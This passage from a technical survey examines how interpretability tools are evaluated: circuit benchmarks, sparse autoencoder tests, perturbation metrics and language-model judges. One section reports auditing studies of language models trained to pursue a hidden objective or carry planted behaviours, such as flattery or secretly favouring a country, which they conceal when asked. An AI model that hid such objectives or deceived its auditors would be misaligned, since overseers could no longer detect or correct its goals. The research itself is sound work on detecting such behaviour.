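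For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do the Mary-and-John task with a circuit they had chosen. The tool being tested scores every edge, and the benchmark measures how often an edge in the true circuit outranks one outside it (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). MIB's other circuit tests measure faithfulness instead, because they use ordinary models whose circuits nobody knows. The figures below compare the two kinds of test on the same task.

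| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance from full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact replacement of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact replacement did best of these methods on GPT-2 but worst on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples. But random noise would pull an AUROC towards 0.5, so a score of 0.28 probably has a more systematic cause. A model trained to contain a chosen circuit may behave differently from one that learned the task by itself. If so, tests with known answers have a general weakness, because the models they use may not be typical.

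### Two definitions of a good circuit

For ordinary models, MIB first defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the right answer's lead over the answer to the altered prompt, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same lead as the full model. To avoid depending on one threshold, the benchmark computes $f$ for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and combines the results in two ways:

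$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit. CPR rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the full model. CMD penalises any departure from the full model, so lower is better. (The GPT-2 column above is CMD.)

Suppose one tool's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 when they contain up to 20% of the edges, 1.5 from there to 50%, and 1 beyond that. Its CPR is 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.50 = 1.05, and its CMD is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. A second tool with a faithfulness of 1 at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, so it ranks below the first tool on CPR but above it on CMD.

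The two definitions imply that CMD is at least as large as the gap between CPR and 1. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2. One series of circuits can't have both scores, so they must come from different circuits, presumably built by ranking edges by signed effect for one score and by the size of the effect for the other.

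The choice also affects whether edges or nodes look like the better unit. These are scores for a multiple-choice task in Llama 3.1 8B, from the two papers:

| Method | Unit | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Edge | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Edge | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Node attribution patching | Node | 0.32 | 1.69 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | Node | 0.33 | 1.87 |

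Circuits made of edges do clearly better on CMD, and circuits made of whole nodes on CPR. Mueller and colleagues conclude that node circuits do poorly on both measures, which is true for most tasks but not this one. Nodes are a reasonable choice here for finding which parts of the model push it towards the right answer, but edges are better for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

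In the shared task, a competition on the same benchmark, one of the strongest entries on CMD resampled the data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples. This suggests that unstable edges are often not worth keeping. Even strong methods did not do well everywhere. On the Mary-and-John task, a method that traces whole paths had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen 2.5, where random circuits have 0.72.

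### Looking for a variable inside the model

MIB also tests whether a tool can find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried one in 17 + 25. If a feature of the model holds that carry, replacing its value with the value it has for 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

The next results are averages over the layers of Gemma 2 2B. One column is for finding a city's country, and the other is for finding the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

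| Features swapped | Country | Answer position |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from labelled examples | 57% | 77% |
| Selected ordinary neurons | 53% | 63% |
| Selected SAE latents | 49% | 51% |
| The entire activation | 49% | 44% |

Labelled directions scored highest, as expected, because that method can learn whatever the test requires. It is fairer to compare SAEs with neurons, because both methods select from a fixed list with the same procedure. SAE latents were generally no better than neurons across the benchmark. Mueller and colleagues used public SAEs and did not search exhaustively over settings, so the result is evidence against the SAEs that people actually download, but it remains unknown whether another width or L0 would have done better.

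None of the methods found a convincing carry variable in MIB's addition task, and in Gemma all of them performed at chance. The task's "known answer" is a guess about the model's algorithm, and a model may add numbers in some other way. A low score can therefore mean either that the tool missed the variable or that the model has no such variable.

### The best SAE depends on the test

The full paper on SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), covers more than 200 SAEs of seven types and eight tests. RAVEL and one-latent probing are among them. Another is spurious correlation removal. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell professors from nurses partly by gender, because all the professors in its training data were men. The researcher switches off a few latents linked to gender and measures how much of the possible improvement this achieves:

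$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

If accuracy on balanced data rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 0.95, the score is (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60), or about 0.43.

The absorption test detects gaps like the one in the "animals" latent that doesn't activate on dogs. It uses first letters because the right answer is always known. A classifier trained on the model's activations learns to recognise words that start with S, and the test finds the latent that does so best. It then finds words that the classifier gets right but where the latent doesn't activate, and checks whether another latent, perhaps one for the word "short", supplies the missing information.

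Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The differences between types were clearest at the largest size:

| Test | What it rewards | Result at about 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Preserving the model's predictions | Matryoshka slightly behind |
| Absorption | Latents without gaps | Matryoshka best, ReLU worst |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact at a time | Matryoshka best; scores generally rise with L0 |
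| Spurious correlation removal | Isolating a concept in about 20 latents | Matryoshka best |

A researcher who chose an SAE type by reconstruction, the traditional test, would reject the type that does best on the other three tests. The best dictionary size also depends on the test. As the dictionary grew, correlation removal and absorption both got worse for every type except Matryoshka, while reconstruction generally improves with size. Karvonen and colleagues originally concluded that no combination of size and sparsity did well on everything. Since adding Matryoshka SAEs, they think a large one with an L0 of 50 to 150 may be a good choice for many tasks.

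A ranking can also change for reasons that have little to do with the design. In the first release, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other types, but they ranked worst after Karvonen and colleagues improved the training procedure. They think the earlier dictionaries scored well because many of their latents were dead, meaning never active. Dead latents explain nothing, but they lower the absorption score because they can't absorb anything.

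The best SAE therefore depends on the task. Even for a given task, SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

### Comparison with simple methods

For a practical user, the obvious comparison is often with a method that needs no explanation tool. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained classifiers on either a language model's activations or SAE latents. They expected latents to help most in difficult conditions, so they also tested with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

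Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether classifiers built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would help a practitioner who picks the method that does best on held-out training data. They compared a toolbox of ordinary classifiers with one that also included SAE classifiers. Simply counting wins would have been misleading, because two equally good methods will each win on about half of the datasets by luck. SAEs won on some individual datasets, but adding them to the toolbox brought no consistent improvement. The researchers also found simple methods that exposed mislabelled data and spurious correlations about as well as SAEs did.

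*AxBench* (2025) compares methods for steering, which means making a model bring a concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. On Gemma 2 models, asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9, and SAEs averaged less than 0.2. In a separate test of detecting concepts, SAEs had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with about 0.94 for taking the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

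Mueller and colleagues regard their own result for SAEs as consistent with *AxBench*. But the poor steering result seems to come partly from the benchmark's rule for choosing latents, which is one more setting. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) points out that a latent that responds to a concept in the input may have little effect on the output. Choosing latents by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as good, which brought it close to some methods that learn from labelled examples.

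Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give a more general reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Both comparisons start from a concept that somebody has already named. When labelled examples of it exist, a method that learns from them has an obvious advantage. An SAE needs no labels, so it can suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

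This seems to describe correctly what the negative results cover, but it doesn't show that SAEs are good at discovery. That claim needs its own test against a simple baseline. For finding patterns in a collection of texts, the baseline might be a language model that reads a sample and proposes hypotheses. For finding unexpected behaviour in a model, it might be an investigator who just talks to the model.

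### Tests with people

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation has people, often without special expertise, do a simplified task. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal measure and no people. It is the cheapest of the three, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once studies with people have validated the kind of explanation being tested.

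Every test described so far in this section is functionally grounded. Subhash and colleagues defend such measures as a way to screen methods before paying for a user study. For example, a method for advising loan applicants isn't worth testing on real applicants if its advice fails a computer check. Their argument justifies rejecting methods that fail, but it gives much less reason to trust those that pass.

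In a common human-grounded test, people predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data. People first saw examples of the model's decisions, with or without explanations. They then predicted its decisions on new inputs without explanations, because an explanation can give away the answer. If a map highlights "dreadful" in a review, anyone can guess that the model called the review negative, even without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal found clear benefits in only a few cases, including LIME on tabular data. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

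Colin and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment with attribution maps for images, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, and found that the maps' usefulness depended on the task. The maps helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, and of one that sorted leaves by features most people don't know. They did not help people understand a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs. Faithfulness scores were poor predictors of which methods would help.

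### Auditors looking for planted behaviour

Auditing exercises are closer to the job many researchers want these tools to do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in AI training would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective investigated the model. Three discovered it, using techniques that included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it.

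The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. The exercise shows that an SAE can be part of a successful audit, but not how much the SAE contributed, because the teams with SAEs also had the data, which may have been enough on its own. A cleaner design would give half of the teams everything and the other half everything except the SAE, though this would be slow and expensive with human teams.

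AI agents make such comparisons much cheaper. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, which the models don't disclose when asked. An agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and the benchmark records how often it identifies the behaviour. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used another AI model to generate many varied prompts. Some tools revealed the relevant evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent identify the behaviour more often.

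This last finding is a good reason not to rely only on the earlier kinds of test. A tool's output may contain the right clue among hundreds of irrelevant ones, and the agent may not recognise it. The result covers one way of using the tools, and a better agent or a human expert might get more out of them. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. Still, these exercises measure usefulness as defined at the start, which is how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it.

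### A framework for all the tests, and the standards

Barez and colleagues bring many of these tests together in a framework with five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of prompts on which the components have a real effect |
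| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Performance lost when they are removed |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use it? | Increase in the share of errors that people fix |

They recommend choosing baselines before running the tool and reporting all five dimensions, not only the favourable ones. This guards against the common practice of inventors testing their own method only on what it does well.

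Scores for the parts of a dimension can differ for good reasons. In the earlier example of edges A and B, a circuit that contains only A is fully sufficient but has a necessity score of zero. Averaging the two scores would hide the redundancy between A and B.

Barez and colleagues define specificity as an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours, so the score depends on which controls the analyst chooses. If removing a circuit lowers performance by 0.6 on the target and by 0.2 on each of three controls, specificity is 0.6/1.2, or 0.50. With only one of those controls, it would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Two specificity scores are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same controls.

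The framework's stability score should be read together with how stable the model is. In an adversarial test on GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in each sentence with a synonym. The 20 most active SAE latents before and after the change had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.37. But the model also changed its next-word prediction for 21% of such replacements, and in those cases a faithful explanation ought to change too.

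Barez and colleagues set no passing threshold for any dimension. They say that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and will need calibration against evidence. They also warn that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies, and that human evaluation is a bottleneck. Their section on the framework defines the measures for people but reports no new study that uses them.

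Formal standards don't require companies to measure whether their explanations help anyone. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US standards agency NIST asks that a system give reasons for its outputs, that users can understand those reasons, that the reasons correctly reflect how the system works, and that the system operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The second principle is close to human interpretability and the third to faithfulness, but NIST sets no minimum score for either. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes methods of explanation and gives guidance on which objectives they suit, but it has no pass mark either.

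## When the test has settings of its own

A pass mark would mean little unless the test were always run the same way, because tests have settings too. An evaluator setting is a setting of the test that scores an explanation, not of the tool that produced it. Scoring a circuit by whole nodes instead of edges was one example. When a sweep compares scores, its result depends on both kinds of setting. For example, the attribution method in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) divides an image into a grid, and the paper tried grids from 5 to 10 cells wide on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Finer grids tended to do better on a test called Deletion and coarser grids on a test called Insertion, so an analyst sweeping the grid size would end up at opposite ends of the range depending on which of these two standard tests they used.

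### Deletion and Insertion step by step

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in 2018. Deletion replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with some fill, runs the classifier and records the probability of the original class. It then replaces the next batch, and continues until nothing of the image is left. With $L$ batches, the score is the average of the recorded values:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(k)})$$

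Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ batches. A good map makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from the fully replaced image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better.

The analyst has to choose the order of removal, the fill and the size of each batch. Removing the most important pixels first mainly tests the top of the ranking, and removing the least important first tests the bottom. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that restoring the most important pixels first produces the same images as removing the least important first, in reverse order. Deletion and Insertion therefore test different ends of the ranking even when they use the same fill, and they usually use different fills. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*,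 follow the common practice of using black for Deletion and a blurred copy of the image for Insertion, and subtract the Deletion score from the Insertion score.

A small example shows how much the fill can matter. Suppose a classifier looks at two pixels with brightness $a$ and $b$, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and outputs $0.6a + 0.4(1-b)$. In the image, pixel A is white and pixel B is black, so the output is 1. Map 1 ranks A first and Map 2 ranks B first. These are the outputs as Deletion removes one pixel at a time:

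| Fill | Map 1 (A, then B) | Score | Map 2 (B, then A) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Mid-grey | 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.77 |
| White | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.73 |

Map 1 scores better with a black or grey fill, and Map 2 scores better with a white one. If the test removed both pixels in one step, the two maps would get the same score with every fill.

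Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that something similar happens in any linear model. Painting a pixel black changes the output by the pixel's weight times its brightness, so black favours methods that compute this product, such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Adding random noise changes the output by an amount that depends only on the weight, which favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad. They also scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 different fills, and the Deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill.

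### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with half its pixels painted black is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the probability falls, the classifier may have lost evidence or may be handling a strange image badly, and the score doesn't show which.

Picard and colleagues measured an image's strangeness by its distance, inside the model, from the nearest training image. About 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the Deletion score came from images close to it. They think Insertion mainly rewards maps that quickly make the picture look normal again. The Insertion ranking was fairly stable across fills, but if they are right, that is because every version of the test shares this flaw.

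No ordinary fill solved the problem. Fills that removed more information also produced stranger images, and the classifier often predicted some class confidently even when only fill remained. A generative model can paint in something realistic, but it may replace snow with more snow when the classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. Picard and colleagues instead searched for an image that produces no activity just before the classifier's final layer. This gave a better trade-off, but the fill differs for every classifier, which makes scores harder to compare between classifiers.

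In text, the same weakness makes it possible to raise scores without improving anything. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, studied two common scores for explanations that highlight words. If $x$ is the full text, $e$ the highlighted words and $f$ the model's confidence in its original answer, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x)$$

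Higher scores are better for both. If a model is 70% sure a review is positive, and 40% sure after the highlighted words are removed, the comprehensiveness is 0.3.

Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell whether an input was a full text, only the highlighted words or only the remainder, and wrapped the model in a program that used it. The program returned the model's normal answer for a full text, but reported zero confidence in that answer when given only the remainder and full confidence when given only the highlighted words. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or the highlighted words. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

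This shows that the scores depend on how a model treats fragments of text that no user would submit, but it took deliberate tampering, so it doesn't show that ordinary scores are wrong. Training the model on such fragments would make them familiar, but the analyst would then be explaining a different model.

### The UiT study and what followed

Nobody has to tamper with a model to get a better score if changing the test is enough. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, a study led from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, tested how far a researcher could go using only settings that are common in published work. They allowed three batch sizes, three fills (two kinds of noise, and blur) and a choice of whether to normalise the map, for 18 combinations in all. They compared plain gradients, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) and layer-wise relevance propagation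 (LRP), which passes the classifier's output back through its layers to the pixels. These are Deletion-style scores for handwritten digits, where lower is better:

| Fill | LRP | Plain gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blur | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |

LRP went from last place to first because of a change that few readers would have questioned.

They also searched the 18 combinations for those that favored a chosen method, and report improvements of up to 130%. Some of that improvement seems to come only from how the scores are calculated. Each digit has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps, and the scores look like sums over those steps, not averages. One set of "manipulated" scores for the digits is 12.07, 9.72 and 11.53, just under half of the original scores in the top row. Doubling the number of pixels removed at each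 step would alone have this effect, and the order of the methods is unchanged.

The reversals are more worrying. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods came first under some combination of settings, although two of the three wins were by only about 0.4 points on scores near 20. On ImageNet, plain gradients stayed first in every comparison the search produced. But they had the worst average rank over all 18 combinations, so some settings must rank them behind the others, and the search did not find those settings.

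As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The analyst ranks the $M$ methods from 0 (best) to $M-1$ under every combination $a$ in the set $A$, then averages:

$$\text{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}$$

Across Wickstrøm and colleagues' four datasets, LRP got 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and plain gradients 0.41. A method that finished first, second and third equally often would get 0.33, so LRP and KernelSHAP did only slightly better than that. The rank is harder to manipulate than a single score, but it takes much more computation. As Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge, it also depends on which methods are compared and on someone's judgment about which settings are acceptable.

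Later researchers have responded in different ways. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) blames inconsistent fills and cut-offs for conflicting results between papers, and keeps every setting of its tests fixed. This makes the comparisons within the paper fair, but readers can't tell whether another reasonable choice would have given a different order. Møller and colleagues did vary the fill, for three methods on one classifier. The scores are Insertion minus Deletion, so higher is better:

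| Fill | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |

The three methods kept their order, although Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.199 with black fill to 0.063 with blur. The researchers who ran the test also developed Ra-NEM and trained it to do well on these curves with these three kinds of fill, so the test suits it. The result is compatible with the reversals that Picard and colleagues found, because three methods with large gaps between them can keep their order under changes that reshuffle fifteen methods with small gaps.

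### Language models as judges

Researchers often score SAE latents with a language model as the judge, as Heap and colleagues did in their comparison of trained and random models. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls this automated interpretability scoring, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the details for SAEBench. One model is given 15 passages with the active tokens in brackets and writes a description of the latent. The judge is given the description and 14 new passages, of which 2 are among those where the latent is most active, 2 come from a weighted sample and 10 are random. It predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of the 14 that it gets right. If the latent is inactive in all the random passages, a judge that always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 0.71. A score of 0.80 is only 0.09 above that baseline, and the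 baseline depends on the mix of passages, which is an evaluator setting.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a bigger leak in fuzzing, a test in which the judge decides whether marked tokens fit the description. In the stored results for a GPT-2 SAE on Neuronpedia, the software had put an average of 1.9 marks on passages where the latent was active and 3.6 on the others. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. A rule that used only the number of marks in a passage and information about how many the software puts on inactive passages had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which read the descriptions. A similar rule without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

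Chen then gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks. The counting rule now scored no better than chance, but the score of a Llama judge changed by only 0.001, so the judge had evidently not been using the marks. The published gap of 0.03 between two dictionaries changed by 0.004. A high fuzzing score on the original data is weak evidence that a description is good, because a rule that ignores the description does better. But Chen found no evidence that published rankings are wrong.

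Rankings of individual latents are less stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the wording of the descriptions and the model that writes them. For Pythia-160M, the average score for detection, in which the judge picks out whole passages, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections. But for three of the four kinds of score they tested, the ten best latents on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Someone who used one of those three scores to pick a few latents for steering would be choosing almost at random.

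They also conclude that these choices affect scores more than the type of SAE does. In simulation, where the judge predicts the activation on every token, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance on Pythia and the type of SAE for less than 7%. But these are shares of the variance in scores for single latents. Averaging over 250 latents divides the noise from the draw by about 16, so a modest difference between two types of SAE could show up reliably in the averages. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the choice of texts, which moved the mean simulation score from 0.567 to 0.705.

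The choice of judge may matter less than the choice of examples. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people and language models each tried to spot the one passage that didn't activate a latent among passages that did. Across latents, the human and model scores had a correlation of 0.84.

### More attempts, higher scores, same order

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim varied several of these choices at once. They studied small language models whose training forces most weights to zero, in the hope that the remaining weights are easier to understand. They set each weight in their sample to zero in turn and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model then wrote up to 150 short rules for when it matters, such as "the token is *import*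 or *from*".

The language model only writes the rules here, and component ablation does the judging. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns (the recovery). They then do the opposite, keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply (the inverse). The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{inverse})$$

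A rule with a recovery of 0.90 and an inverse of 0.20 scores 0.80. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half the tokens.

Keeping the best of many rules raises the pass rate, partly through luck. If each bad rule had an independent 2% chance of passing, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 100 bad rules passed. In the actual sweep from 1 to 150 candidate rules, the pass rates for the sparse models rose until about 100 candidates and then levelled off. Switching between four language models changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger language models producing more passes. The four models under study ranked in the same order in every sweep, including one that varied the pass threshold.

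To remove the luck, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim retested each winning rule on new text. The strictest test required a reliably good average over ten new samples. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
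| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. The top model's rate is about 3 times the bottom model's in the first column and about 38 times in the last. These results support the claim that the sparse models have more interpretable weights, but not any particular figure for how many more.

The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and use the same text. The code model may rank first partly because simple rules about single tokens probably work better in Python than in prose. The sweeps also left out an influential setting, which is how far back a rule can look. For a weight that helps decide when to close a quotation, the best rule scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. Nobody knows whether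 the models would rank in the same order if every weight had to be explained with the simpler rules.

### Crossing tool settings with evaluator settings

An evaluator setting that raises or lowers every score by about the same amount changes the absolute scores but not the order. One that helps some explanations more than others can change the order too, as the handwritten digits showed. To find out which kind they have, analysts can score every tool setting under every evaluator setting, using the same images and seeds throughout. Here are invented faithfulness scores for three patch sizes under three fills:

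| Patch size | Black | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 16 pixels | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 32 pixels | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The scores for each patch size differ by more than 0.10 between fills, so a faithfulness score such as 0.58 is meaningless unless the fill is also reported. But 32 pixels ranks last in every column, so the analyst can rule it out. Whether 8 or 16 pixels ranks higher depends on the fill.

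With more settings, it helps to count the pairs whose order reverses. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) counted reversals for methods that infer which genes regulate which. Changing the set of candidate gene pairs reversed 22 of 135 comparisons between methods, or 16.3% (95% confidence interval 11.0% to 23.4%). The share ranged from none of 15 in kidney data to 6 of 15 in immune data, so an overall figure needs a breakdown here too.

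If the order changes, the analyst should first check whether the difference is larger than the noise between seeds and images. The 0.01 gap in the noise column above may well be too small. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of document models, found that on one task two of its metrics could hardly distinguish any of the methods. A reversal on such a metric is not evidence that one method is better than another.

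A reversal that is clearly larger than the noise usually means the evaluator settings test different things. Someone who wants a map that picks out the few decisive pixels has a reason to prefer Deletion, and can use it to choose the grid size as long as they limit the conclusion to that purpose. If there is no reason to prefer one evaluator setting, the sweep has not found a best value for the tool. Averaging the ranks would still produce a winner but hide the disagreement.

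A ranking that stays the same under every evaluator setting can still be wrong, because the settings may all share a flaw. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) used synthetic data, so the features that mattered were known in advance. Tests that alter parts of the input often rated the explanations for one class as better when the known answers favoured the other. Adding a fourth or fifth fill to the table would not reveal this kind of error. Finding it takes a different kind of test, such as a model with a known answer or a task that someone has to complete using the explanation.

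## Choosing a setting and reporting the choice

A sweep produces many explanations, but most readers will see only one. Researchers use a handful of rules to pick it, and they often don't report which rule they used.

### The rules in use

Keeping the published default takes no effort, makes results comparable with earlier work and stops analysts from picking the value that best supports their conclusion. It works well if someone chose the default for a similar model and question, but often nobody did. LIME's kernel width of 0.75 came without an explanation, and a larger blur radius in Meaningful Perturbation made maps noisier for one classifier and smoother for another. Running the tool once with a value below the default and once with a value above it is an easy precaution.

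The setting with the best score may not be the best choice, because a score can leave out things that matter. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, trained SAEs on different layers of models that predict what will happen to intensive-care patients. For one of these models, the earliest layer they tried had the best faithfulness score, 0.216, and the next best layer scored 0.091. They chose the next best layer because, on several tasks, the explanations from the earliest layer matched clinical signs of severe illness hardly better than chance. That may have been the right decision for explanations that clinicians will read, but someone who wanted to know what the model relies on, sensible or not, might have chosen the earliest layer.

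Many researchers plot a score against the setting and choose the elbow, the point where the curve flattens. The elbow's location depends on the plot's axis scale and the range of settings it covers. Suppose that dictionaries of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 latents explain 70%, 80%, 84%, 87% and 89% of the variance. A common definition puts the elbow where the curve rises furthest above a straight line between its ends. The elbow is then at 16,000 latents if dictionary size is on a linear axis, and at 8,000 if it is on a logarithmic axis. Leaving out the largest dictionary also moves the elbow to 8,000 on the linear axis.

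Another rule is to find a range of values over which the explanation barely changes and take the middle, so that a slightly different choice would give nearly the same answer. But an explanation can be stable because it is no longer informative, as with Mahale's circuits of 5,000 or more edges, which all led to the same statement. There can also be more than one stable range. LIME's score for sentence A in the museum report settles near zero for narrow kernels and near 1.45 for wide ones, and there is no particular reason to think a width halfway between is right.

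If performance on the intended task can be measured, it is usually the best basis for choosing a setting. But the measure can leave out something the user cares about. In the unlearning study by Hatua and colleagues, the widest dictionary was the most selective for Llama but also did the most damage to the knowledge that was meant to be kept. Open-ended exploration may have no task score. In that case, indirect checks, such as the decoder-projection score for L0, can rule out some bad values.

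The analyst can also report several granularities together instead of choosing one. This is clearly right for the museum report, because paragraph scores and sentence scores answer different questions and the analyst can explain the difference in a short note. Reporting several granularities takes more of the reader's time, and it lets a reader with a stake in the answer pick the explanation they prefer. Two or three levels are probably enough, each tied to a question that the analyst wrote down beforehand.

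Scores at neighbouring settings are often too close to tell apart. Statisticians commonly choose the simplest option whose score differs from the best by no more than the noise. For explanations, that is usually the coarsest setting, because an explanation with fewer parts is easier to read.

### Why the best score is too good

Suppose five numbers of segments work equally well, each with a true faithfulness score of 0.70. The analyst scores them on 100 photographs, picks the winner, and then scores all five again on 100 new photographs. These results are invented:

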